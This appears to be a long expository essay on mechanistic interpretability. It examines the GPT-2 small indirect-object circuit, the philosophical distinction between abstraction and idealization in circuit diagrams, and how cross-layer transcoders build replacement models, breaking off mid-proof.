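# What is lost when neural network circuits are simplified into diagrams, and whether the rest still explains

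## What a circuit diagram of a neural network is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behavior by what happens inside it. Researchers usually present the explanation as a diagram in which boxes stand for parts of the network, arrows show which part feeds which, and a label on each box gives its job in ordinary words. The diagram depicts a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers hold responsible for one behavior. The network has far more parts than the diagram has boxes, and nearly all of them do something on every input, so whoever draws a circuit has to decide what to drop.

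The standard worked example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that is tiny by present standards. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object. At the time, its authors knew of no larger attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behavior of a language model end to end. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to it on the same model, partly because there was already a circuit to compare against.

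### How the model arrives at a next word

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of that position's running vector, which the field calls the residual stream. Each later part of the network computes something from the running vector and adds the result to it without overwriting it.

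Each of the model's 12 layers has two kinds of parts that add to the running vectors. The first kind, the attention head, moves information between positions. At the final "to" in the example, a head compares a "query" vector computed there with a "key" vector computed at each position so far, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average a "value" vector from each of these positions, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the running vector at "to". When most of the weight falls on "Mary", researchers say that the head attends to "Mary". Each layer has 12 heads, for a total of 144. Each layer also has one MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

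After the last layer, the model rescales the running vector at the final position, a step called layer normalization, and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Training adjusts the network to lower its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 49% for the right token gives a loss of 0.71, and a probability of 100% gives a loss of 0.

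Because the parts only ever add, the vector behind a prediction is a plain sum:

final vector = starting vector + 144 head outputs + 12 MLP outputs

That is 157 terms, and if the rescaling factor is treated as fixed, each logit is also a sum of 157 numbers. This count is too low, because each part takes in the sum of everything that earlier parts added. In each layer, a signal can pass through one of the 12 heads or bypass them all, and then pass through the MLP or bypass it. That gives 26 options per layer and about 95 quadrillion routes from input to output over 12 layers, which is too many to draw even without counting the positions a signal might visit. Circuit researchers assume that a small share of the routes accounts for most of any one behavior.

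### Finding the indirect-object circuit

The first step is to define the target behavior, the exact fact about the output that the circuit is meant to explain. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, 100 English first names, and short lists of places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object ("Mary") minus that of the subject ("John"). The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the indirect object. The indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts.

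The logit difference compares only the two names. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, and most of the rest went to words that are neither name. The 2026 study reports an accuracy of 79.7% on its own version of the task, presumably because it required the right name to beat every other token, not just the other name. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out of the difference, so the target behavior does not include why the model predicts a name at all at that point in the sentence.

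To find out which heads matter, the authors used ablation, which means replacing a part's activity with another value and seeing how the output changes. They found that the crudest version, setting the activity to zero, gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts depend on the usual level of the earlier ones. So they substituted each head's average activity over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. The average keeps whatever is constant across those sentences (for instance, that a head is passing on some name) but loses which name it is. We discuss later how much the results depend on the choice of substitute value.

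They also used a more selective intervention, path patching, which changes only what one head passes to a chosen destination. They ran the model on the original sentence but let the destination receive that head's activity from a three-name sentence, then checked how far the logit difference fell. Starting from the logits, they found three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) whose direct contribution favored the right name strongly, and two whose contribution went against it. Next they looked for heads that affect the queries of the first three and found four. Then they looked for what feeds those four, and so on back towards the input. The end result was 26 heads in seven groups:

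| Group | Heads | Job, according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about a name to the position just after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record where it was |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by a different route, using the output of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring that record to the final position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
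| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over much of the name moving when the name movers are ablated |

The circuit keeps 26 of the model's 144 heads. Each head counts only at the positions where it has a role, so the circuit includes just 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. When the other heads were held at their averages, the logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's value. Researchers call this closeness to the full model faithfulness, and faithfulness scores are more fragile than a single percentage suggests.

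The evidence for the labels is uneven, but it is good for the name movers. They put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. When their outputs were computed as if they attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The authors also tested the S-inhibition heads by replacing their output with output from altered sentences. This separated two signals, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the name. Inverting both signals took the logit difference from 3.55 to -3.16, so the model then favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". Position mattered more than identity, with a weight of 2.31 against 0.99 in the formula the authors fitted.

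The researchers, however, list checks on the duplicate-token heads that they skipped for lack of time. The backup heads also surprised them. Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads changed what they did. The researchers guess that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this.

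### From heads to features

Whole heads are large units, and later work has mostly moved to smaller ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, points out that a single head or MLP layer has many unrelated roles across different texts, and that a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The paper instead builds its circuits from features, which are directions or units inside a network that respond to a recognizable property of the input or output. In the indirect-object case, a natural candidate would be a direction in the running vector that tracks where the repeated name first appeared, regardless of which heads contribute to it.

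Researchers do not read features directly from a network's weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them.

Diagrams with smaller units are still large. Even after pruning, a feature graph for a single prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The 2025 method also holds every head's attention weights fixed at the values they took on the prompt, so its graphs show what moved from one position to another but not why the head attended there. This would be a serious loss for the indirect-object task, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and the graph would have no arrow for that effect.

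### What the drawing leaves out

The 2022 diagram fits on a third of a page. Compared with the network it lacks a good deal:

- The other 118 heads, which the test replaced with averages. The missing 13% of the logit difference is their net effect under that particular test, and it could hide larger contributions that cancel.
- All 12 MLP layers, the layer normalizations and the embeddings. The authors never ablated these when they tested the circuit, so the MLPs ran in full while the circuit scored its 87%. Ablating any one MLP after the first did little. Ablating all eleven of them together pushed the logit difference to -1.1, which means the model could no longer do the task.
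- The reason why S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". The authors say that they do not understand it.
- Differences within a group. Of the eight backup heads only four closely resemble name movers; one of the others mostly copies the wrong name.
- The size of anything. An arrow that carries most of the effect looks the same as one that carries a few percent of it.
- Inputs outside the templates. When the authors inserted a sentence that repeated the indirect object ("Mary had a good day"), the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, and the S-inhibition heads attended to the extra "Mary" too, which is not in the diagram.

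The authors could have printed the effect sizes in the drawing but left them out to keep it cleaner. The drawing also omits what the MLPs do, because the authors did not know.

### Schema and sketch

Philosophers of biology had terms for this difference long before researchers drew circuits of language models. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. In GPT-2 small, the entities are heads, the activities are operations such as copying a name or shifting attention, the starting condition is the sentence, and the end condition is the logits.

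A mechanism schema, in their usage, is a shortened, abstract description of such a mechanism that one can fill in with known parts and activities. Their example is James Watson's diagram of the central dogma of molecular biology, in which DNA leads to RNA and RNA to protein. The diagram has almost no detail, but a biologist can fill in a particular stretch of DNA and work out the order of the amino acids in the protein.

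A mechanism sketch is also abstract, but it has gaps that nobody can yet fill. The biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of protein synthesis showed an energy source and an assembly site, but no step that could put the amino acids in order.

In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver describes a continuum that runs from sketches to ideally complete descriptions, with schemata in between. He also warns about filler terms, words such as "encode", "process" or "inhibit" that name an activity without giving any detail of it. These terms are harmless as acknowledged placeholders, but they create an illusion of understanding when people forget that they are placeholders.

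By these definitions, the indirect-object drawing is mainly a schema. "Mary" and "John" are variables that any two names can fill. Each box comes with a list of the heads that belong in it, and anyone can run the filled-in version and compare its output with the model's. The drawing is abstract but not general, a distinction that Machamer and colleagues are careful to make. It describes one task in one model, and a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the output do not attend to either name.

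In places, though, it is still a sketch. "Inhibition" was close to a filler term until the experiments on position and identity gave it some content. The induction heads were not known for producing a position signal, and how they do so remains a black box. The gaps are activities that nobody has worked out, not missing parts, since every weight of GPT-2 small is public. On the page, these gaps look the same as details that the researchers knew and left out.

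Craver's second scale runs from models of how something could possibly work to models of how it actually does. The recipe that Wang and colleagues start from (collect the names, strike out the repeated one, output what is left) would complete all their sentences correctly, but so would a short computer program. That alone is no evidence that GPT-2 small works this way. The 87% does not settle the question either because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, an explanation can match a model's outputs without matching its internal steps. Philosophers also disagree about whether a schema explains anything before someone fills it in. For this drawing and the much larger ones that have followed it, the questions are what detail the researchers left out, which parts they described as something they are not, and whether what remains still explains why the network gives "Mary" a higher probability than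 "John".

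## How to tell an omission from a misdescription

The indirect-object diagram has no numbers on its arrows, so it omits how much each head contributes without misstating it. The sum of 157 terms behind each logit, by contrast, misdescribes the model. It treats the rescaling factor as fixed, but GPT-2 small computes that factor from each vector it rescales. Researchers who use the sum know this, but they hold the factor fixed because otherwise they could not tell how much of the logit comes from each part.

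Philosophers of science would call the missing numbers an abstraction and the fixed factor an idealization. Anyone can repair an abstraction by adding what is missing, but an idealization contains a false statement that has to be removed first, and people may already have drawn conclusions from it.

### Where the distinction comes from

Martin Jones (2005) and Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) both distinguished leaving something out from getting it wrong. Sánchez-Dorado quotes both in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking* (2025). For Jones, abstraction is "a matter of complete silence" about the features that a model lacks. For Godfrey-Smith, an abstract description leaves out a great deal without meaning to assert anything false, whereas an idealized one "fictionalizes in the service of simplification". An ecologist who simulates an infinite population is idealizing in this sense, as is an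 economist who assumes people are perfectly rational. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel (2013) defended the value of omission in biology, where a diagram of gene regulation can leave out the chemistry and show only which gene acts on which.

Levy later argued that Jones and Godfrey-Smith had the core idea right but added too much to it. Every description leaves something out, as Godfrey-Smith granted, so "abstract" is not much use as a yes-or-no label. Levy instead calls one description more abstract than another if both are about the same thing and the first has less detail. "Some heads raise the logit of 'Mary'" is more abstract than "Three heads in layers 9 and 10 raise the logit of 'Mary'". "GPT-2 small has 12 layers" also has little detail, but it is not a more abstract account of those heads, because it is about something else. On this view, the amount of detail in a description does not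 depend on who wrote it or who reads it.

Levy also thinks that the earlier accounts tie abstractness too closely to truth. In Jones's scheme, abstraction and idealization exclude each other. But a false description, like a true one, can be sparse or detailed. "Three heads in layers 2 and 3 raise the logit of 'Mary'" is wrong, yet it has as much detail as the correct version. A diagram can therefore be both very abstract and idealized, and a reader who sees how much it leaves out still does not know whether the rest is true. The word "abstraction" is most useful for cases where someone drops detail without asserting anything false.

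Levy's other change is to require intention. He counts a mismatch between description and world as an idealization only if the author knows about it and wants it there for some purpose; otherwise it is a mistake. Jones explicitly denied that idealizations have to be intentional. Godfrey-Smith wrote of treating things as having features they clearly lack, which hints at intention, but he did not contrast this with error. Levy's condition seems right, because without it every wrong result in the literature would count as an idealization and could be excused as one. But it also means that to recognize an idealization, readers have to know what the author knew as well as compare the description with the network.

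### Three heads and fifty more

Suppose a model's logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 4.0. Three heads contribute 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6, for a total of 3.0, and fifty other heads contribute 0.02 each, for a total of 1.0. Assume for now that the contributions add and that nothing else affects the difference. A researcher draws the three heads as boxes, each with an arrow to the output, and writes a one-sentence caption.

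| Sentence under the drawing | What the researcher knows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "These three heads supply 3.0 of the 4.0." | The contributions of all 53 heads | Abstraction |
| "These three heads produce the behavior." | The contributions of all 53 heads | Idealization |
| "These three heads produce the behavior." | Only that these three contribute a lot | Mistake |

The statement "These three heads supply 3.0 of the 4.0" is true but leaves out where the other 1.0 comes from, which could be one more head or fifty. A reader can see from the numbers that something is missing.

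"These three heads produce the behavior" is false if the behavior is the full difference of 4.0. The three heads alone would give a difference of 3.0, with odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of "Mary" instead of 55 to 1. A researcher who has measured the other fifty heads and writes the sentence to keep a lecture slide simple is idealizing, while one who stopped measuring after the third head has made a mistake, even if the sentence and the drawing are the same. An idealization can also become a mistake when a second team copies the drawing without learning about the other fifty heads, because they then believe something false that the first team never believed.

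Whether the sentence is false depends on the target behavior. If the researcher only wants to explain why the model prefers "Mary", meaning that the logit difference is above zero, the three large heads are enough. The fifty small heads are also enough, since a difference of 1.0 still favors "Mary" by 2.7 to 1. Someone else could draw the fifty, leave out the three, and claim with equal justification that the fifty produce the behavior. Defining the behavior loosely therefore makes it easier for both a small circuit and its rivals to pass.

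The same three boxes and three arrows allow both the true reading and the false one, because diagrams of this sort have no symbol for "and nothing else". A reader used to electrical wiring diagrams will assume that a missing line means there is no connection, whereas a reader used to road maps, which often leave out footpaths, will not. So the author has to state the intended reading in the caption. For the abstraction, the caption could be "The three largest contributors, 3.0 of 4.0 in total; fifty smaller heads not drawn". For the idealization, it could be "Other heads treated as contributing nothing; their actual total is 1.0".

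Telling an omission from a misdescription gets harder when the researcher tests the drawing by running it. A drawing can leave out a head without claiming anything about it, but in a running model the later layers add up whatever number stands in the head's place, so the researcher has to pick one. The test gives 3.0 if the researcher uses zero for each of the fifty omitted heads. It gives 4.0 if the researcher uses each head's average and that average happens to be 0.02, and the three boxes then appear to account for everything. Either way, the omission becomes a claim about the fifty heads, usually a false one. That is fine as long as the researcher reports the number used for the heads along with the score.

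### When leaving something out distorts the rest

Some philosophers doubt that working scientists can separate omission from misdescription. Sánchez-Dorado argues this using the maps of the Atlantic seafloor that the oceanographer Marie Tharp and her colleague Bruce Heezen published in the 1950s. Tharp left out the water. She also stretched the vertical scale by a factor of 40, because at true scale the Mid-Atlantic Ridge would have looked almost flat, and she shaded the slopes as if the sun were shining on them. Nobody had seen these mountains, and Tharp had only depth soundings along ships' tracks, so she and her colleagues filled the gaps with what they called educated guesses.

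Sánchez-Dorado argues that the omissions and distortions in these maps can hardly be separated, because removing the water required invented shading, and Tharp chose what to remove with a readable ridge in mind. This is a good account of how the maps were made, but a reader can still tell some parts of the finished map apart. The water is missing, but no one would infer that the Atlantic is dry. The stretching is false, but the caption to the team's explanation of their method gives the ratio, so anyone can correct for it. The guesses are a more serious problem because a guessed mountain looks the same as a measured one, and until a ship sailed over the spot, neither Tharp nor her readers could know whether it was there.

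The worry is stronger when causes depend on each other. Sánchez-Dorado cites an example from the philosopher Collin Rice, in which leaving the environment out of an account of development distorts what genes contribute to it. The invented model can show the same effect if we drop the assumption that contributions simply add. Suppose ten of the small heads also feed the largest one, which would supply 0.9 instead of 1.4 without them. The statement "These three heads supply 3.0 of the 4.0" is still true of the intact model. But a reader who imagines the three heads running by themselves will expect them to supply 3.0, when they would supply 2.5.

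When the name mover heads in GPT-2 small are removed, backup heads make up for most of the lost performance. A number measured in the intact model is therefore safe to report as long as the author doesn't present it as a prediction of what happens when parts are missing, though people mostly want circuits for making such predictions.

Leif Hancox-Li reaches a more radical conclusion in *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice* (2020). The political philosopher Charles Mills had criticized theories of justice for idealizing, but accepted abstraction as harmless. After studying formal models of injustice, Hancox-Li finds Mills's distinction unhelpful. As Sánchez-Dorado reports his argument, nobody can tell the two apart in general without first deciding what the model is for. People call an omission an abstraction if it does no harm to that purpose, and an idealization if it leaves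 out something that makes a difference.

This describes fairly well how people use the words, but it confuses whether a caption is false with whether the falsehood or omission matters. The caption "These three heads supply 3.0 of the 4.0" stays true even if the missing 1.0 turns out to be what everybody needed to know. Relativity to purpose is also less of a problem in circuit research than in political philosophy, because researchers have to write down the target behavior before measuring anything. If they change the target from the size of the logit difference to its sign, the same omission stops mattering, but at least everyone can see what changed.

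### Is the difference in the content or in the thinking?

The philosopher Demetris Portides objects to using a description's content to distinguish abstraction from idealization. He argues that philosophers who compare finished descriptions with the world overlook the thinking that produced them. In his view, scientists abstract by extracting the features that interest them, not by starting with a complete description and removing details, as these philosophers suppose. Abstraction and idealization are therefore, he thinks, two ways of using one mental capacity, selective attention.

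He is right about how people find circuits. Wang and colleagues added heads as they found them, rather than writing down the jobs of all 144 and then deleting 118. Stuart and Kozlov (2024) go further in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*. They use abstract art and scientific case studies to argue that some abstraction is "generative" and should not be thought of as taking away. Sorting 26 heads into seven jobs is plausibly an example, since it adds an organization that nobody could have read off the list of heads. Tharp did something similar when she joined scattered soundings into a continuous ridge.

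But an account of how researchers think when they simplify a circuit cannot replace an account of what they write about it. Imagine two researchers who attend to the same three heads for the same reasons. One writes that the heads supply 3.0 of the 4.0, and the other writes that they supply all of it. Only the second has written something false, although both were equally selective. A reader can check the sentence against the network if the model is public, but cannot check what the researcher was thinking. The researcher's thinking does matter for telling an idealization from a mistake, and Levy's account already uses it for that. Portides's point about extraction is also a useful warning that nobody has a list of everything a circuit leaves out, because nobody removed those things one by one.

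### What each idealization commits its author to

Admitting to a falsehood does not justify it. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) treats the distortion as intentional, as Levy does, and sorts idealizations by the reason for introducing them. Each reason leaves the researcher with different work to do. Rohwer and Rice's *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (2013) describes Weisberg's scheme in some detail, then argues that it is incomplete.

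**Galilean idealization** introduces a distortion to make a problem tractable. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without resistance. He had no vacuum, so he used the least resistant medium he could get and assumed that bodies fell in it about as they would in a vacuum. The eventual aim is a completely accurate description, so scientists who idealize for this reason should remove the distortion as their methods improve. Rohwer and Rice add that the idealization is no longer justified once the obstacle is gone. Ernan McMullin, who coined the term in 1985, seems to have required less. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, his condition was that scientists could replace the idealization at least in principle.

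The fixed rescaling factor is a fairly clear case of omission, and its effect is easy to measure. A researcher can remove a head, let the model recompute the factor, and compare the new logit difference with the one the simple sum predicted. Researchers who rebuild a network from features track a similar omission with error nodes, which carry whatever the features fail to reproduce.

**Minimalist idealization** is meant to be permanent. The researcher wants a model that contains only the core causes, the ones that make a difference, and misdescribes everything else to show that it doesn't matter. Weisberg's example, also used by the philosopher Michael Strevens, is the usual explanation of Boyle's law, which assumes that gas molecules never collide with each other. Real molecules do collide, but at low pressure the collisions don't change the predicted behavior of the gas. Strevens considers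 the false assumption informative because it shows that the collisions make no difference.

Most circuit diagrams probably aim at this, and the researcher must then show that the diagram distorts only what makes no difference to the behavior. In the invented model, this cannot be shown if the target behavior is the full difference of 4.0, because removing the fifty heads lowers it to 3.0. If the target is only the preference for "Mary", the fifty heads count as irrelevant because the preference survives without them. But it also survives without the three heads, so they count as irrelevant by the same test. Removing one group without changing the behavior shows that the behavior does not need that group when the rest is in place, not that the other group is the core.

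Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that philosophers who defend idealizations like this assume a model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, each with its own contribution to the model's success. He doubts that the assumptions behind such a division usually hold. Transformers are easier to divide this way than most things scientists model, because the last step before the logits splits into separate terms when the rescaling factor is fixed. But these terms cover only what each head adds directly. In earlier steps, the heads depend on each other, so Rice's objection applies in full.

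**Multiple-models idealization** means building several models instead of seeking a single best one. Weisberg took the idea largely from the biologist Richard Levins, who argued that modelers' goals trade off, so that making a model more precise, for instance, makes it less general. The US National Weather Service uses three models with incompatible assumptions because together they give the best forecasts. A circuit researcher could defend a false diagram this way by publishing one circuit that reproduces the 4.0 on a particular prompt and another, smaller one that holds up across many prompts, and stating what is lost in each. The defense requires both the several models and the statement of trade-offs, so someone who has published only a single diagram cannot use it.

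Rohwer and Rice think none of this covers some models in evolutionary biology. In the Hawk-Dove game, animals compete for a resource. Hawks fight until they win or are injured, and doves display and back off. If an injury lowers fitness more than the resource raises it, neither strategy takes over, and the share of hawks settles at the fitness gained from the resource divided by the fitness lost to injury. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually and whose members meet in random pairs. John Maynard Smith and George Price wanted to show that selection on individuals *could* produce restraint in fights, which many biologists had thought required selection on groups, rather than to describe any particular species. Rohwer and Rice call this hypothetical pattern idealization and say such a model can be explanatory without being an explanation.

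Circuit research also has models of this sort, such as the recipe Wang and colleagues started from, which strikes out the repeated name. But once a researcher fills the boxes with particular heads from a particular network, the diagram describes that network, and the researcher can no longer excuse a false arrow by saying the diagram was only meant to show a possibility.

### How far an idealization has to be reversible

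Philosophers call checking or undoing an idealization "de-idealization". McMullin's main example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which the electron obeyed Newtonian mechanics. Arnold Sommerfeld soon extended the model to include relativity. The extended model gave more accurate energy levels and predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum, and it matched Bohr's for an electron much slower than light. So Bohr's successes had not depended on ignoring relativity.

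Critics object that this is rarely possible. *Deidealization*, by Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan, examines cases from economics and argues that scientists cannot simply reverse their simplifications. Modelers tend to start from something simple and add to it, so there is often no fuller description to go back to. Angela Potochnik goes further, arguing that some idealizations are permanent because scientists have no interest in removing them.

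Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, reply that the critics demand too much. If justifying an idealization meant returning to a complete and true description of the world, no physicist could do it, since even Sommerfeld's model of the atom gave the proton no internal structure. They ask only that the idealized model be close to a more realistic one, which may have idealizations of its own. Whether it is close enough depends on the purpose. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions. They also allow people to keep using the simpler model after the check.

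In the clearest cases, a fuller equation has constants that can be set to zero to recover the simplified one. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. Johannes van der Waals's equation has one constant for each of these effects, and setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law. Physicists can therefore work out when the ideal gas law is a good approximation, namely at low pressure and high temperature.

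The invented model has a dial too, if its contributions simply add as they did at first. Let the fifty small heads run at a fraction *s* of their normal strength:

logit difference = 3.0 + 1.0 × *s*

At *s* = 0 the model matches the three-box drawing, and at *s* = 1 it is the actual network. The model prefers "Mary" at every setting from 0 to 1, so the drawing is adequate for claims about which name the model prefers. It is less accurate about the size of the difference, which at *s* = 0 is 25% below the actual network's 4.0. To get within 5% of 4.0, the researcher would have to restore 80% of what the small heads do.

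Often there is no such dial, either because several false assumptions are hard to separate or because the result jumps as the dial approaches its limit. Luo and Chua use black holes to show what to do then. The first exact solutions of Einstein's equations that contained singularities assumed perfect symmetry, and many suspected that the singularities came from that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved, without assuming the symmetry, that singularities arise under much more general conditions. A comparable check on a circuit would be to look for the same signal with a method that does not share the first method's false assumption. If the position signal from the S-inhibition heads also appeared in an analysis that never held other heads at their averages, the averages could not have produced it.

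Scientists can also compare the idealized model directly with measurements. Physicists adopted Bohr's model largely because it gave a value close to the measured Rydberg constant, but they later abandoned it. Circuit researchers make the same kind of comparison between a circuit's logit difference and the full model's, and a good match supports the circuit about as much as it supported Bohr's model.

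Numerical idealizations are much easier to reverse in neural networks than in models of atoms. Luo and Chua rule out full reversal because nobody has the full description of a physical system, but anyone can run GPT-2 small in full. A researcher can undo every numerical idealization at once by switching everything back on. This shows how large the total gap is but not which idealization caused it, so the researcher still has to undo them one at a time. If "inhibition" is the wrong name for what a head does, restoring weights won't correct it.

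### Four questions for every removal

For anything that drops out or changes on the way from network to diagram, a researcher can report the following:

1. Is it omitted or misdescribed?
2. Did the author know?
3. What was the purpose?
4. How far can someone reverse it, and has anyone tried?

The answers for the indirect-object circuit vary a good deal from one removal to the next:

| Removal | Omitted or misdescribed | Known | Purpose | Reversible |
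|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect sizes on the arrows | Omitted | Yes | A cleaner drawing | Fully, by printing the measurements |
| Other 118 heads at their averages during the test | Misdescribed | Yes | To see how well the 26 heads do without them | Fully, by letting the heads run |
| One label for eight backup heads, one of which mostly copies the wrong name | Misdescribed, for that head at least | Yes | Fewer boxes, presumably | Fully, by splitting the group |
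| What the MLPs do | Omitted | Yes | None; the authors did not know | Not until someone works it out |

Every row has "Yes" under "Known" because the table was compiled from what researchers reported about their own work, and they cannot report mistakes they have not noticed. At most, they can list what they did not check, as Wang and colleagues did for the duplicate-token heads, so that others know where to look.

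## Replacing the network's parts with readable features

MLPs make it hard to draw a circuit out of features. An MLP layer sends the running vector through a large set of neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly. A concept that enters the layer spreads over many of them, so no single arrow connects it to a concept in a later layer. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network to imitate the MLPs with readable features, put it in the MLPs' place, and draw the circuit of the result. Every arrow in the finished diagram describes this altered copy, called the replacement model. They test separately whether the original works the same way.

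### The cross-layer transcoder

A transcoder imitates an MLP by predicting its output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. The older sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead uses features to reconstruct the activity at one point in the network. An SAE can show what the model represents at that point, but it can't stand in for the MLP's computation as a transcoder does.

In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the running vector at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Let x(ℓ) be the running vector at layer ℓ, y(ℓ) the real MLP output there, and a(ℓ) the list of feature activations. The encoder computes

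a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

The matrix E(ℓ) has one row per feature, and each row yields a score for how strongly the running vector points in that feature's direction. JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. The decoder then adds up what all features so far write to this layer:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstruction of y(ℓ), and each matrix D holds the vectors that one layer's features write to another layer. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

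reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over layers and features of tanh( c × ‖D_i‖ × a_i )

D_i is all the output vectors of feature i concatenated, and the researchers choose the constants λ and c. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about λ to the second loss however strong it is, and the total is roughly λ times the number of active features. The factor ‖D_i‖ keeps training from lowering the penalty by making activations tiny and output vectors huge. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction, so a readable result comes with some error.

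For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Transcoders for other developers' models have errors of similar size. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes open software for training such transcoders, reports that they explain about 70 to 80% of the variance on GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

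### Running the copy without corrections

In the full replacement model, the reconstruction replaces every MLP output, while attention runs as usual. Small errors now compound across layers. The first layer's error shifts the running vector, so the next layer's features receive an input slightly different from any they were trained on, and their own errors shift the vector further.

Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They drew the prompts from varied text but, to avoid trivial cases, kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement is presumably higher on ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used 50 prompts for each stage of a narrow family of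 tasks, so the two figures are hardly comparable.

A copy that gives a different answer from the original half the time, even on tokens chosen to be hard, is a poor basis for explaining why the original gave its answer. The researchers therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt.

### An exact match on one prompt

The corrected copy is the local replacement model. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, who carried the method over to image generators, set out its construction as three substitutions. The researchers run the original model on the prompt, record its internal values, and then

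1. hold the scaling factor of each layer normalization at its recorded value;
2. hold all attention weights at their recorded values;
3. replace each MLP with its transcoder plus a recorded error, which is the real output minus the reconstruction.

None of this changes the output on that prompt. The copy and the original start from the same vectors. The first layer's attention applies the same weights to the same vectors, so it adds the same thing. The MLP's stand-in adds

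ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

which is what the MLP itself would have added. The second layer therefore receives the same running vector as in the original, and the argument repeats up to the logits.

Freezing attention and normalization keeps the arrows simple, though the match doesn't require it. With both frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, and a feature's score before that threshold is exactly the sum of its incoming arrows. Each arrow's strength is the activation of its source feature times a weight that is fixed for that prompt. The recorded errors appear as error nodes, which are included in the same sum.

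The proof of the match does not require the transcoder to be accurate. A transcoder that always outputs zero would also pass, because the recorded error would then be the whole MLP output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that exact agreement on a prompt does not show that the features recovered the computation, because the agreement includes whatever computation the method assigned to error nodes.

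The match also holds for only one prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, because the errors are computed from that prompt. Suppose an MLP adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary" on one prompt and the features account for 1.7 of it. The error node adds the missing 0.3, so the total is right. On a second prompt, the MLP adds 0.5, but the features give 0.9. The correction should now be −0.4, but the local model built for the first prompt still adds 0.3 and gets 1.2 instead of 0.5.

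### Why a perfect reconstruction would not be enough

Better transcoders would shrink the error nodes, but that alone would not show that the features work the way the MLPs do, a property Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. They concede that even a transcoder with zero error on its training text might have learned a different function that matches the MLPs there but not elsewhere. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same worry from Chris Olah, one of their co-authors.

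For SAEs, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that zero error does not even settle which features there are. The proof takes the simplest possible activity, a vector that only ever varies along one direction, v. Choose any direction u at right angles to v, and any angle θ between 0 and 90°, and define two features:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

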